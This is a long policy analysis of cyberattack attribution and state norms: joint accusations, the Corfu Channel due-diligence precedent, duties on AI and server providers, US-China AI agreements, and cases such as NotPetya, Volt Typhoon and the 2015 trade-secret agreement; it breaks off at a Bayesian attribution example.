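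A joint accusation can disclose a fair amount about how intrusions were carried out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *APT40公告* (2026) is the Chinese-language edition of an advisory by agencies in Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Germany and elsewhere. It describes two intrusions by the group APT40, with timelines, techniques and advice on detection. Its title attributes the group's methods to China's Ministry of State Security, but no section is devoted to proving that connection.

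How much the extra signatures add depends on how the signatories reached their conclusions. Suppose each of three agencies would endorse a false accusation one time in ten. If they investigate independently, all three will endorse it only once in a thousand times. If two of them trust the first without checking, all three will still endorse it one time in ten. Real cases fall somewhere in between, because allies share intelligence and often watch the same hackers. Allies seldom disclose in a joint statement who checked what.

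China makes a cruder version of this objection. In July 2026, after the United States and Paraguay said they had found intruders linked to China in Paraguay's government systems, Lin urged such countries not to be Washington's "geopolitical tools", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026). He offered no evidence that Paraguay had merely followed Washington's instructions. As the victim, Paraguay could also examine its own computers.

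Joint accusations partly substitute for an independent body because they let a government show secret evidence to other governments without publishing it. Governments that sign risk their own credibility and their relations with the accused. But most of them are the accuser's allies, so they mainly persuade other allies. If Canada blames a state for a breach, one signature from a country that trades heavily with that state and has no alliance with Canada would probably do more to convince a Kenyan diplomat than five more from NATO members.

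## The case that norms can bind without naming the attacker

In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage from naval mines in its waters, although nobody could prove that Albania had laid them. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn approaching ships. If the same reasoning applies to cyberattacks, a victim may not need to identify its attacker or convince other states that it has identified the right one.

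A norm might bind states in four ways even when no attacker has been named. States can hold the host country responsible, judge an operation by what it does, impose duties on the companies whose services attackers use, or rely on habits of restraint and on private channels for asking questions before making accusations.

A hypothetical case can show how much each of these can achieve. An AI agent breaks into a German power company through rented servers in New Zealand. It steals an engineer's password, maps the network that controls the substations and installs a program that could cut off the electricity. The company finds the program before anyone uses it. Investigators know the servers' addresses and have a copy of the program, but they do not know who rented the servers or gave the agent its task.

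### The mines in the Corfu Channel

In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain suggested that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's agreement, but it could not prove this. The International Court of Justice found that the minelayers remained unknown, but still held Albania responsible. In the court's view, Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it had not warned the ships. The court relied on every state's duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights.

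Britain had no direct proof of what Albania knew. The judges let it rely on inference because a state that controls its territory also controls most of the evidence there. But they said that control alone did not prove knowledge. The victim of a cyberattack would find the inference harder to make. Albanian lookouts could see the channel, but no government can watch every rented server, and few people would want it to.

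The judgment also limits what a victim can do on its own. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to collect the mines as evidence, and the court ruled that this violated Albania's sovereignty. By the same reasoning, Germany might break the law if it hacked into the servers in New Zealand to find out who was renting them.

The court awarded Britain about £844,000, but Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

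### What a host country has to do

Norm 13(c), the UN norm against knowingly letting others use one's territory for internationally wrongful acts, applies the principle of the Corfu Channel judgment to cyberspace. According to the UN experts' 2021 guidance, a state that learns of such an act, or is warned of one in good faith, should take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and address it. The state does not have to monitor everything on its networks, and if it lacks the skills to respond, it can ask other governments or companies for help.

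For New Zealand, reasonable steps would probably mean acknowledging Germany's warning, getting the hosting company to disconnect the servers and preserve its records, opening an investigation, and sharing the results as far as its privacy laws allow. These steps would not have to succeed. If the records contain only a false name and a cryptocurrency payment, New Zealand has still done its part, even though Germany doesn't know who attacked it.

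Germany therefore has to locate the servers but not the person using them. Locating the servers is usually easier, although the ones in New Zealand might only be relaying traffic from another country. Germany would then have to send the same request to that country, and perhaps to the one after that.

Norm 13(c) poses a more awkward problem because it refers to "internationally wrongful acts", which only a state can commit. On a literal reading, Germany would have to show that a state was behind the intrusion before New Zealand had to do anything about it. The Corfu Channel judgment avoids this by referring to acts contrary to other states' rights. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes a similar approach to private hackers. Its test is whether the operation would have violated the victim's rights if the host state had carried it out, and whether the consequences were serious. An intrusion that has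 not yet cut off anyone's electricity might not meet the second condition.

States also disagree about whether due diligence is law in cyberspace. Germany, France, Japan and the Netherlands say it is, while Britain, Israel and New Zealand are not convinced. Britain argues that states would hardly have called it a voluntary norm if it were already settled law. If it is law, a government that ignores Germany's warning commits a wrongful act of its own, and Germany may take countermeasures against it without knowing who the hackers are. Otherwise, Germany can complain or respond in unfriendly but lawful ways.

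New Zealand would almost certainly help Germany whichever view is correct. The legal duty matters more when the host is unfriendly, but such a host can claim that it looked and found nothing.

AI makes due diligence harder by shortening the time a state has to respond. Storm-0940, using ARTEX, completed some intrusions in three hours or less, and few governments would answer a foreign request that quickly. Due diligence should work better against long campaigns, such as the one in which ARTEX servers targeted Canadian organisations for several months.

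### Judging an operation by what it does

A victim that cannot say who attacked it can usually describe what the attacker did. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), from the German think tank Interface (formerly Stiftung Neue Verantwortung), builds on this and finds the UN norms too vague to guide anyone who plans or suffers an attack. For example, Germany's legal definition of critical infrastructure covers only some of its hospitals, so someone who read the UN norm protecting such infrastructure together with German law could conclude that disrupting a small hospital was acceptable.

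Interface proposes seven "red flags" for state-backed operations outside armed conflict. An operation raises one if it does any of the following:

- injures or kills people, whatever the hackers intended
- causes widespread psychological harm, for example by exposing health records
- interferes with elections or other ways of choosing leaders
- causes physical destruction or major physical disruption
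- plants malware or keeps access in civilian infrastructure for later disruption
- prepares for war by compromising military systems
- escapes the hackers' control, or never had proper supervision

The list came from 34 interviews, a survey with 29 respondents and a workshop in Berlin. The working group focused on Chinese campaigns, but Interface also gives examples that China would readily cite, including the malware that damaged Iran's centrifuges and malware planted in Russia's power grid.

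Victims can often see the relevant features. Analysts can tell from the code whether malware spreads on its own, whether it has a reliable kill switch and whether it can operate industrial equipment. Interface also warns against using AI-written code without a thorough review, because the hackers may not understand how it will behave. But the flag about losing control also covers governments that let contractors or patriotic hackers work without supervision, and a victim can't see that unless it knows who attacked it.

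The German case is easy to classify because Interface considers operations against electrical grid networks "inherently irresponsible", on the grounds that a compromise would almost certainly affect civilians. Germany would not need to prove that the intruder planned a blackout. That helps because it is often impossible to tell a spy from a saboteur in a grid network, and a spy can become a saboteur during an operation. Intelligence agencies that want to study other countries' power grids, including those of some German allies, may be less willing to accept the rule.

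The flags could bind a state without any attribution if its own officials checked the list before they started an operation. Interface thinks cyber operators seldom try to comply fully with norms, but that they do weigh the political consequences and the risk of retaliation. Attribution therefore still matters, because an operator who expects to remain anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation.

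Attribution also matters when the victim responds. Interface recommends a firm response once technical attribution reaches a sufficient level of confidence. Its options include summoning ambassadors, sanctions, indictments and military measures, all of which need a target. Without one, Germany could remove the intruder, strengthen its defences and try to disrupt the servers the attacker is using, which in this case are in a friendly country and belong to somebody else.

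Germany could also ask other governments to condemn the operation. A government that is afraid to accuse China or the United States might still sign a statement that nobody should plant malware in a power grid. A few such statements would make it harder for a state to claim later that it had not known the limits. But signing requires little of a government, and whoever planted the malware could sign too.

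### Duties on AI companies and server companies

Attackers often buy the services they use in an attack. The hackers in the German case rented servers, and they may also have paid for access to an AI model. Governments can regulate the companies that sell these services without knowing which customers are hackers.

A company that hosts an AI model can check who its customers are, reserve the riskiest capabilities for people it has vetted, look for signs of hacking in its usage records and close accounts. A server company can check customers' identities before renting out a machine. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, because foreign hackers were using American servers. If New Zealand had such a rule, whoever attacked the German company would have needed convincing false papers or a server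 company in a country with looser rules.

Norm 13(i), under which states should try to stop malicious tools from spreading, gives these measures some support at the UN. The norm applies to states, so an AI company has a duty to screen its customers only if a national law or its own policy creates one.

Cutting off an attacker mostly protects later victims. If an AI company notices suspicious activity after a day and closes the account at once, an agent that needed three hours to get into the German network will have got in 21 hours earlier. The attacker can also open another account, steal one, or divide the work among several so that each request looks harmless. If the company responds by blocking more requests, it will also obstruct defenders, because a security tester hired by the power company will ask the model many of the same questions as an attacker.

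Open-weight models are a bigger problem, because if the attackers downloaded the model and ran it on their own computers, there is no account to close. The server company in New Zealand could still disconnect them, unless they had used hijacked machines and dealt with no supplier. Supplier duties therefore work best against attackers who are careless or who need a model that only a company can provide.

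Governments can impose duties on potential victims too. Britain plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The bill would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A regulator can fine a power company for poor security without knowing who exploited it. The government had not decided whether the rules should cover its own services, but after the attack on the pensions department it promised to review the question.

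### Asking before accusing

A state may leave foreign power grids alone because it wants other states to leave its own alone. This reciprocity does not require public accusations, but each state needs some idea of who is complying. If a government finds malware in its grid every month and suspects a rival each time, it may stop holding back, even without proof.

Habit requires less information, because a military that routinely removes hospitals and power stations from its target lists can keep doing so whatever other countries do. But a new government or a war could end the practice.

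A private channel can keep misunderstandings from undermining restraint. In the German case, officials could use the UN's directory of contacts to ask several governments whether they knew anything about the program in the power company's network. An innocent government could say so and perhaps help. A guilty one could deny everything and quietly call off the operation, which would make the grid safer even if Germany never learned who was responsible. A guilty government seems most likely to do this if the AI agent had gone further than its owners intended, since they might be relieved to hear where it was.

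Once alerted, though, the hackers might instead erase the evidence or switch to a part of the network that Germany has not searched.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. That is sensible, because a new channel is of little use if officials on each side don't know who is calling or whether to believe them. But the record of such links is not very encouraging. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to set up a link for cyber incidents, and within three years Russian hackers had broken into the Democratic National Committee.

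### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States announced that they would establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". China's list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), also includes an AI dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

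ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, whose statements about the dialogue and the channel use almost the same wording. The White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by" November instead of "in" November. The two governments rarely describe a meeting in the same way, but they had agreed on a text on this subject.

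The text is very short, and neither government's wording mentions cyberattacks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Germany could not use the channel. If the German power company were American, Washington could reasonably treat the intrusion as an AI incident and ask Beijing about it, but Beijing could reply that it was an ordinary cyberattack and outside the channel's scope.

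### What they said in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and had discussed superintelligence without defining it. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the same day that Trump still opposed international rules.

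On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work.

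China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more modest. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. It does not record Trump's agreement or mention guardrails, military decisions or the incident channel.

| Commitment | How it is known |
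|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September) | Written down by both governments |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication (September) | Written down by China as something still to be concluded |
| AI to remain under human control (November) | Written down by China as Xi's view |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI (November) | Reported in the press, absent from China's account |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI (November) | Said by Bessent in an interview, absent from China's account |

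The understanding about military decisions could matter a good deal if it covers cyber operations, because an army that kept to it could not let an AI agent choose power companies and attack them unsupervised. But the victim could not check whether an officer had approved the attack, because the same program would be in the German network either way. Even if both sides signed it, such a rule would depend mainly on their willingness to police themselves.

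### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office published four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
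- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Only Britain has written these down, and Burnham didn't need any other country's agreement to announce them. The principle behind them, that humans must always keep control of AI, is very close to what Xi said in Shenzhen. Governments will probably find the principle easy to endorse and the inspections harder.

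The Compact's guardrails mostly concern developers, so it deals more with supplier duties than with restraint between states. If it worked, an AI company whose model had attacked the German power company would have to report the incident promptly, and Germany might learn something about the account's owner. This reporting duty would not help if the attackers had downloaded the model.

Burnham also said the speed and nature of the attack on the pensions department suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. The announcement does not name an attacker, but Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences, both of which could begin before an attacker was named.

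### Which of these enforce a norm

Enforcing a norm requires a known offender. Of the four approaches, only due diligence can enforce a norm between states while the attacker is unknown, because it treats the host country as the offender if it fails to act. Germany can penalise a host country that ignored its warning. This enforces the host's duty to act, but not the attacker's duty to leave power grids alone.

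Governments can enforce supplier duties against companies under national law. Between states, these duties only reduce harm, by making attacks harder or stopping them sooner. Channels reduce the risk that a victim retaliates against the wrong country. Judging an operation by its features does not penalize an anonymous attacker, but it can prepare other governments to respond once someone identifies the attacker. Self-restraint can prevent an attack altogether, which is better than punishing one, but it only works in states willing to hold back.

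In the German case, New Zealand would probably disconnect the servers, an AI company might close an account, and Germany's allies would condemn the operation. Every government Germany asked would deny involvement. The electricity would stay on, and whoever planted the program could rent more servers and try again.

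## What has followed when governments named attackers

Attackers usually try again after governments name them. Kello (2021), in *Cyber legalism*, writes that Western nations have a "glaring punishment problem" in cyberspace, where other states keep attacking their interests while Western leaders keep warning how serious this is. If norms lack force only because victims can't identify attackers, confident accusations should lead to punishment, and punishment to better behaviour.

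### Sony Pictures

On 24 November 2014 hackers crippled Sony Pictures' computer network, and over the following weeks published its emails and several unreleased films. The studio was about to release a comedy about the assassination of Kim Jong-un. On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea. Two weeks later President Barack Obama imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations and ten people. In September 2018 American prosecutors charged a programmer, Park Jin Hyok, who was presumably in North Korea and out of their reach.

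None of this had much visible effect. The prosecutors accused the same hackers of stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 and of releasing WannaCry in May 2017. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit.

North Korea is a poor test of whether punishment works, because it was already under heavy sanctions and had little left to lose. Hacking also earns it money that sanctions stop it from earning in other ways, so more sanctions could even make hacking more attractive. By the time the United States blamed it for WannaCry, Washington was largely asking others to act. The White House adviser Tom Bossert called on companies to deny North Korea the means to attack, and praised Microsoft for having acted on its own initiative the week before, according to R Street Institute's *How should international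 law treat cyberattacks like WannaCry?*

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, Russian state hackers used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to release NotPetya, which destroyed data in Ukraine and then spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House roughly estimated the damage at $10 billion, and American prosecutors later counted nearly $1 billion in losses at just three victims.

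Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, and Canada, Australia and several other countries joined them. The White House promised "international consequences". A month later the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the GRU, partly because of the attack. The EU imposed sanctions on the GRU unit responsible on 30 July 2020, and in October 2020 American prosecutors charged six of the unit's officers in an indictment that also covered the attack on the Winter Olympics.

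The accusation came six days after the unit's attack on the Olympics, too late to affect it. But in October 2019, after the first round of sanctions, the GRU disrupted thousands of websites in Georgia, according to the British and American governments. In 2022 it attacked Ukraine's power grid again. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine and accepted the consequences of a war, so an indictment was unlikely to have much effect on its decisions.

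Russia does not seem to have released another self-spreading program that did as much damage abroad as NotPetya. Western governments' accusations may have contributed to this, but NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, which gave the GRU a separate reason to be more careful.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had broken into American critical infrastructure. In February 2024 the agencies added that the group had been inside some networks for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war. The FBI had just obtained a court's permission to remove the group's malware from hundreds of American routers. China denied involvement, and one of its government centres said Volt Typhoon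 was a ransomware gang. By November 2024 security researchers were reporting that the group had started to rebuild its network of hijacked routers.

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, targeted telephone companies. American agencies announced in November 2024 that hackers affiliated with China had stolen call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government and politics. In January 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a company in Sichuan for its part in the campaign. The joint accusation against three Chinese technology companies in August 2025 concerned much the same activity. The group continued to operate afterwards and has reportedly used an AI tool.

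In December 2025 the United States reportedly shelved a plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon because it wanted to protect a trade truce. If the report is right, Washington chose not to impose the sanctions even though it was confident about who was responsible.

It is also unclear which norm the sanctions would have enforced. Salt Typhoon was spying, which none of the eleven UN norms forbids as such. Volt Typhoon is closer to a violation, but norm 13(f) covers damaging or impairing infrastructure, and a group that only keeps its access has not yet damaged anything.

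### The indictment of 2014 and the agreement of 2015

The best evidence that accusations can change a state's conduct concerns China's theft of trade secrets. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) traces the growth of American pressure from the exposure of a Chinese military unit in February 2013. Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying soon made it awkward for the United States to complain. On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers, the first time the United States had charged foreign government personnel with hacking for commercial gain.

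The officers stayed in China, but Canadian police had arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman whom prosecutors charged that August with stealing designs for American military aircraft. He pleaded guilty in March 2016. Indictments can therefore lead to prison, but mostly for people who travel abroad.

In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against foreign hackers, and in September newspapers reported that he was considering using them against China. A week before Xi Jinping's state visit, Obama said he was preparing measures to show the United States was not just "mildly upset". On 25 September the two presidents promised that their governments would not hack foreign companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, or knowingly help anyone else to do so. The agreement did not cover spying on each other's governments and armies.

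### How far the intrusions fell

FireEye then examined whether China had kept its commitment. It reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests, and found that they had broken into victims' networks 262 times between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these intrusions, 182 were at American organisations and 80 were elsewhere. FireEye drew on its own investigations and its monitoring of customers' networks, so it could have missed intrusions at organisations that used another security company or none.

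FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions by Chinese groups in April 2014, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Two years later, breaches by these groups were down 90 per cent, according to *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story published by Fortune.

The count of active groups also fell, from 60 or 70 in 2013 to 13 between September 2015 and June 2016, but this overstates the decline because the 13 include only groups that broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan. Other groups were active in Russia and the rest of Asia during the same months.

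### Why they fell

The decline in Chinese cyberattacks began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met, so the dates do not support crediting their agreement. FireEye did see a further drop just before Xi's visit, but thought China might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment during the trip. Some Obama administration officials took the decline as proof that their policy had worked, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

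The dates fit the indictment much better, since the decline began within months of it. But several other things were happening in China at the time, which makes the indictment's effect hard to isolate. Segal (2016), who directed cyber policy research at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, added explanations in *Cyber Week in Review* that FireEye had not considered.

| Explanation | In its favour | Against it |
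|---|---|---|
| Indictment and threat of sanctions | The fall began soon after the indictment | Other changes came at the same time |
| The Obama–Xi agreement | A further drop before Xi's visit | The fall was already under way |
| Xi's military and anti-corruption reforms | Xi was centralising military hacking and punishing officials who used state resources for themselves | The new cyber force dates only from the end of 2015 |
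| Stealthier or choosier hacking | Some groups changed their tools after exposure | Hard to test, because nobody can count undetected intrusions |
| Better defences | FireEye counted only successful break-ins | Defences would have had to improve very quickly |

The groups did not behave as if they had all received the same order. One used the same tools and servers against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them. A third apparently stopped attacking American victims and broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan instead, though it still used hijacked American servers. If the indictment influenced the third group, it protected American companies partly by diverting attacks to Asian ones.

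FireEye itself credited a mixture of Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure. The company had an interest in crediting public exposure, because that included the 2013 report by Mandiant, which it had since bought. Segal noted that FireEye was congratulating itself.

Even a perfect count of intrusions would not show whether China had kept its promise. The agreement banned theft that helps companies compete, so an investigator would have to find out what happened to the stolen files. FireEye saw hackers collect data on navigation software, which could help either an air force or a company that sells such software. In April and May 2016, it found Chinese groups inside four firms involved in making semiconductors but did not see them take anything.

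### The agreement after 2016

In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China was violating the agreement and that the government had seen hacking and attempted theft of intellectual property increase over the previous year, according to Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says*. But he also said that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement, the South China Morning Post reported.

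China may have complied for a time and then stopped when relations with Washington soured. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a less charitable reading, in which Beijing never meant to give up commercial espionage and only intended "to stop getting caught". The numbers would look much the same in either case.

An accused state that hides its attacks better looks, from the outside, like one that has stopped. Anyone measuring whether accusations work therefore needs a reliable way to attribute later attacks.

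The agreement did give the United States a specific commitment that it could accuse China of breaking. The US Trade Representative did so in spring 2018, in a report that "helped set the stage for tariffs" on Chinese goods, according to *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018). The tariffs had several other motives and probably would have happened even without the hacking. Still, tariffs on a major trading partner are a much heavier penalty than charges against five officers who never leave their country.

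The Chinese case had three features that the others mostly lacked. The United States wanted one specific practice to stop, it had a credible threat that it had not yet carried out, and China's president had an upcoming state visit that he did not want disrupted. Governments that made accusations over NotPetya and Sony imposed penalties but offered no comparable deal in exchange for a change in behavior.

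### How often governments accuse, and how quickly

Public accusations have become fairly common. Eichensehr's 2020 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, lists several from a few months of that year. Canada, Britain and the United States warned that Russian intelligence services were targeting research on COVID-19 vaccines, the United States issued an alert about North Korean bank robberies, and American prosecutors charged hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Governments have accused only a few countries, though. Joyce told a conference in Scotland that the countries that had blatantly attacked others could be counted "on one hand", according to OODA Loop.

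Governments vary enormously in how long they take:

| Attack | First formal accusation by | Time from attack to accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | United States | 25 days |
| Polish energy grid, December 2025 | Britain and the EU | About 7 months |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | United States | About 7 months |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Britain and the United States | Nearly 8 months |
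| Winter Olympics, February 2018 | Britain and the United States | 2 years 8 months |
| TV5Monde, April 2015 | France, as the victim | 10 years |

These are famous cases, so they are weak evidence about the average. A list of accusations also leaves out the many attacks over which governments never accuse anyone. But a delay of about seven months seems normal even for a serious attack, which is soon enough for sanctions but far too late for self-defence.

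Evidence about what accusations achieve is scarcer. Finnemore and Hollis (2020), in *Beyond Naming and Shaming*, conclude that accused states uniformly deny the charge or decline to comment, and do not change their behaviour. China's conduct after 2014 may be an exception. Finnemore and Hollis assess the practice as a whole and do not count attacks before and after each accusation. FireEye did count them, but only for one country, using one company's customers, and without a comparison group of hackers who had not been accused.

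A comparison between accused and unaccused states would also be hard to interpret. Governments tend to accuse states that attack them persistently, and persistent attackers are likely to attack again whether or not anyone accuses them. An accusation may have reduced the number of attacks even if the accused state kept attacking.

### The accusation of 13 July 2026

On 13 July 2026 European governments made one of their most ambitious attempts to impose consequences for cyberattacks they had attributed. The EU publicly accused Centre 16 of Russia's FSB of controlling several threat groups, including Turla, which had used Iranian hackers' tools and servers. EEAS's *Cyber / Russia* lists nine targeted EU members, including France, where the centre had spied on government bodies since 2010. The most serious charge was sabotage in Poland, including at combined heat and power plants. The attack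 failed but could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people in winter, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*.

The EU imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations, its largest set of cyber sanctions so far and the first it adopted in parallel with Britain, according to EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026). Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations, though ten of them were connected to a media company, Rybar, and not to hacking. NATO condemned Russia the same day in its *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026). Germany summoned the Russian ambassador, and France said it would do the same.

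Many countries acted together and attached penalties. This was close to what CSIS had asked for when it said that others file away and ignore accusations by a single government.

The penalties were mostly asset freezes and travel bans, according to WSLS's *EU targets Russian intelligence officers* (2026). These will have little effect on a Russian intelligence officer who has no assets in the EU and no plans to travel there. They may hurt hackers-for-hire and private companies more, since these are more likely to want foreign customers. The sanctions also did not match the accusation well. WSLS reported that they focused on Centre 16, but the EU's statement mentions no officers of the centre, and those it says were penalised include officers of the GRU, a different agency.

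There was already some reason to doubt that condemnation would be enough. The EU and NATO denounced Russia's cyberattacks and sabotage on 18 July 2025, five months before the attack on Poland's grid, according to Agence Europe's *EU and NATO denounce Russia's hybrid activities*. The EU singled out the GRU that day in EEAS's *Hybrid threats / Russia*. Probably neither the GRU nor the FSB was very worried, though the FSB may instead have thought that the warning did not apply to it.

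It is too early to say whether the July 2026 sanctions worked better. In October and early November, hackers got into the cooling systems of nearly 100 shops in at least 11 European countries and turned some freezers up to 55°C, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Denies It’s Behind Freezer Attacks at European Supermarkets* (2026). Two pro-Russian hacker groups claimed responsibility, but some analysts doubted them, the Kremlin denied involvement, and EU officials blamed nobody. If groups working for Russia were responsible, the sanctions failed to deter the sort of people they were aimed at, but otherwise the attacks have no bearing on whether the sanctions worked.

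After acting in July, the EU sanctioned another organisation on 16 November for cyberattacks on government bodies, infrastructure and companies in Ukraine, the United States and the EU, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026).

### Warning defenders and gathering allies

An accusation can be worth making even if the accused ignores it, most practically because it can help potential victims. According to Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services*, 18 agencies from 12 countries signed an advisory warning that Centre 16 was getting into critical infrastructure through compromised routers. A water company that reads the advisory can check its routers the same day. The advisory on Volt Typhoon also helped American utilities, which might otherwise never have looked for an intruder that had damaged nothing.

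Most of this benefit comes from the technical details, not the attacker's name. An engineer can replace a vulnerable router without knowing who is exploiting it. But knowing the name helps a company judge how worried to be. A utility might tolerate a small risk from thieves but spend much more to keep out an agency that has just tried to black out part of Poland.

Accusations also help to form coalitions. Officials from Britain, America, Australia, Canada and New Zealand gave this as one reason for naming attackers at the conference where Joyce spoke. Within days of the July accusation, Romania told the first plenary of the UN's Global Mechanism that it had joined other EU members and allies in condemning groups under Russian control, according to the UN transcript. The coalition consisted mainly of states that already distrusted Russia, but Britain and the EU now have some practice in imposing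 sanctions together, which should make the next set quicker.

### Accusations as proposals for a norm

Finnemore and Hollis think accusations can also create the norms they appear to enforce. They begin by asking why shaming works so badly in cyberspace. Shaming depends on agreement that the conduct is wrong. Everyone accepts that torture is wrong, so a government accused of it almost never defends it, but denies the facts or says that what it did was something else. States agree much less about hacking, so an accused government can dismiss a charge without looking like an outlaw.

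In their view, an accusation is often an "opening bid". The accuser describes an operation, says it was bad, and implies that nobody should do such things. Other governments can accept the proposal, accept it only for some cases, or reject it. If enough accept it over the years, it becomes a norm. It might even become customary international law, which requires that states generally follow the practice and believe the law demands it.

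The 2014 indictment illustrates this, whether or not it reduced intrusions. American officials had long insisted that spying for national security was acceptable but stealing trade secrets for companies was not. Many governments didn't recognize that distinction. By charging the five officers with commercial theft, the United States made it part of a formal accusation. Xi endorsed the distinction sixteen months later, and the leaders of the G20 did so in November 2015. Xi's endorsement allowed the US Trade Representative to accuse China in 2018 of breaking its own promise.

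Most governments take little care to establish norms when they accuse others of cyberattacks. Finnemore and Hollis observe that governments do not invoke international law in these complaints, which makes the law look weak or irrelevant. The R Street Institute thought the American accusation over WannaCry might have missed a chance to clarify the rules on armed conflict and on intervention in other states' affairs. The EU did somewhat better in July 2026, when it said that some of the hackers had acted under Russia's "instructions, direction or control", the test that the law of state responsibility uses for private groups. But it did not say which hackers, and it told Russia to respect the UN norms and international law without saying which norm or rule Russia had broken.

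Accusers also have to follow the rules they propose. The United States has reportedly planted malware in Russia's power grid, which makes it awkward to argue that Volt Typhoon should not have prepared to disrupt American infrastructure. China might reasonably ask whether the proposed rule would also apply to the United States.

False accusations could distort this process too, which is part of Eichensehr's case for making accusers publish evidence.

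Finnemore and Hollis also argue that someone can make an accusation without naming a culprit, by saying in effect that "we do not know who did this, but it happened, and it was bad". Eichensehr objects that an accusation has to accuse somebody. She is probably right about the word, but officials do condemn kinds of attack without waiting for an attribution. EU officials did so when they called the freezer attacks a deliberate attempt to disrupt Europe's food supply and blamed no one. They could not punish anyone on that basis, but a government later caught tampering with another country's food supply will find it harder to say that nobody had objected before.

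## How much doubt deterrence can tolerate

When Britain blamed the GRU for the attack on the Winter Olympics, it said it was at least 95 per cent sure. The decision would have been harder at 70 per cent. The certainty a victim needs before it responds depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Whether its threats deter anyone depends on how often attackers leave enough evidence for it to be that certain. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others will do, offers a way to calculate both the certainty needed and the deterrent effect.

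### Three suspects and a fingerprint

Suppose someone hacks a ministry, and the ministry has three suspects. Before looking at the evidence, it uses past attacks to set prior probabilities of 0.6 that A did it, 0.3 that B did and 0.1 that C did. It then finds a fingerprint, perhaps an unusual piece of code, that appears in 80 per cent of A's attacks and 10 per cent of B's and of C's.

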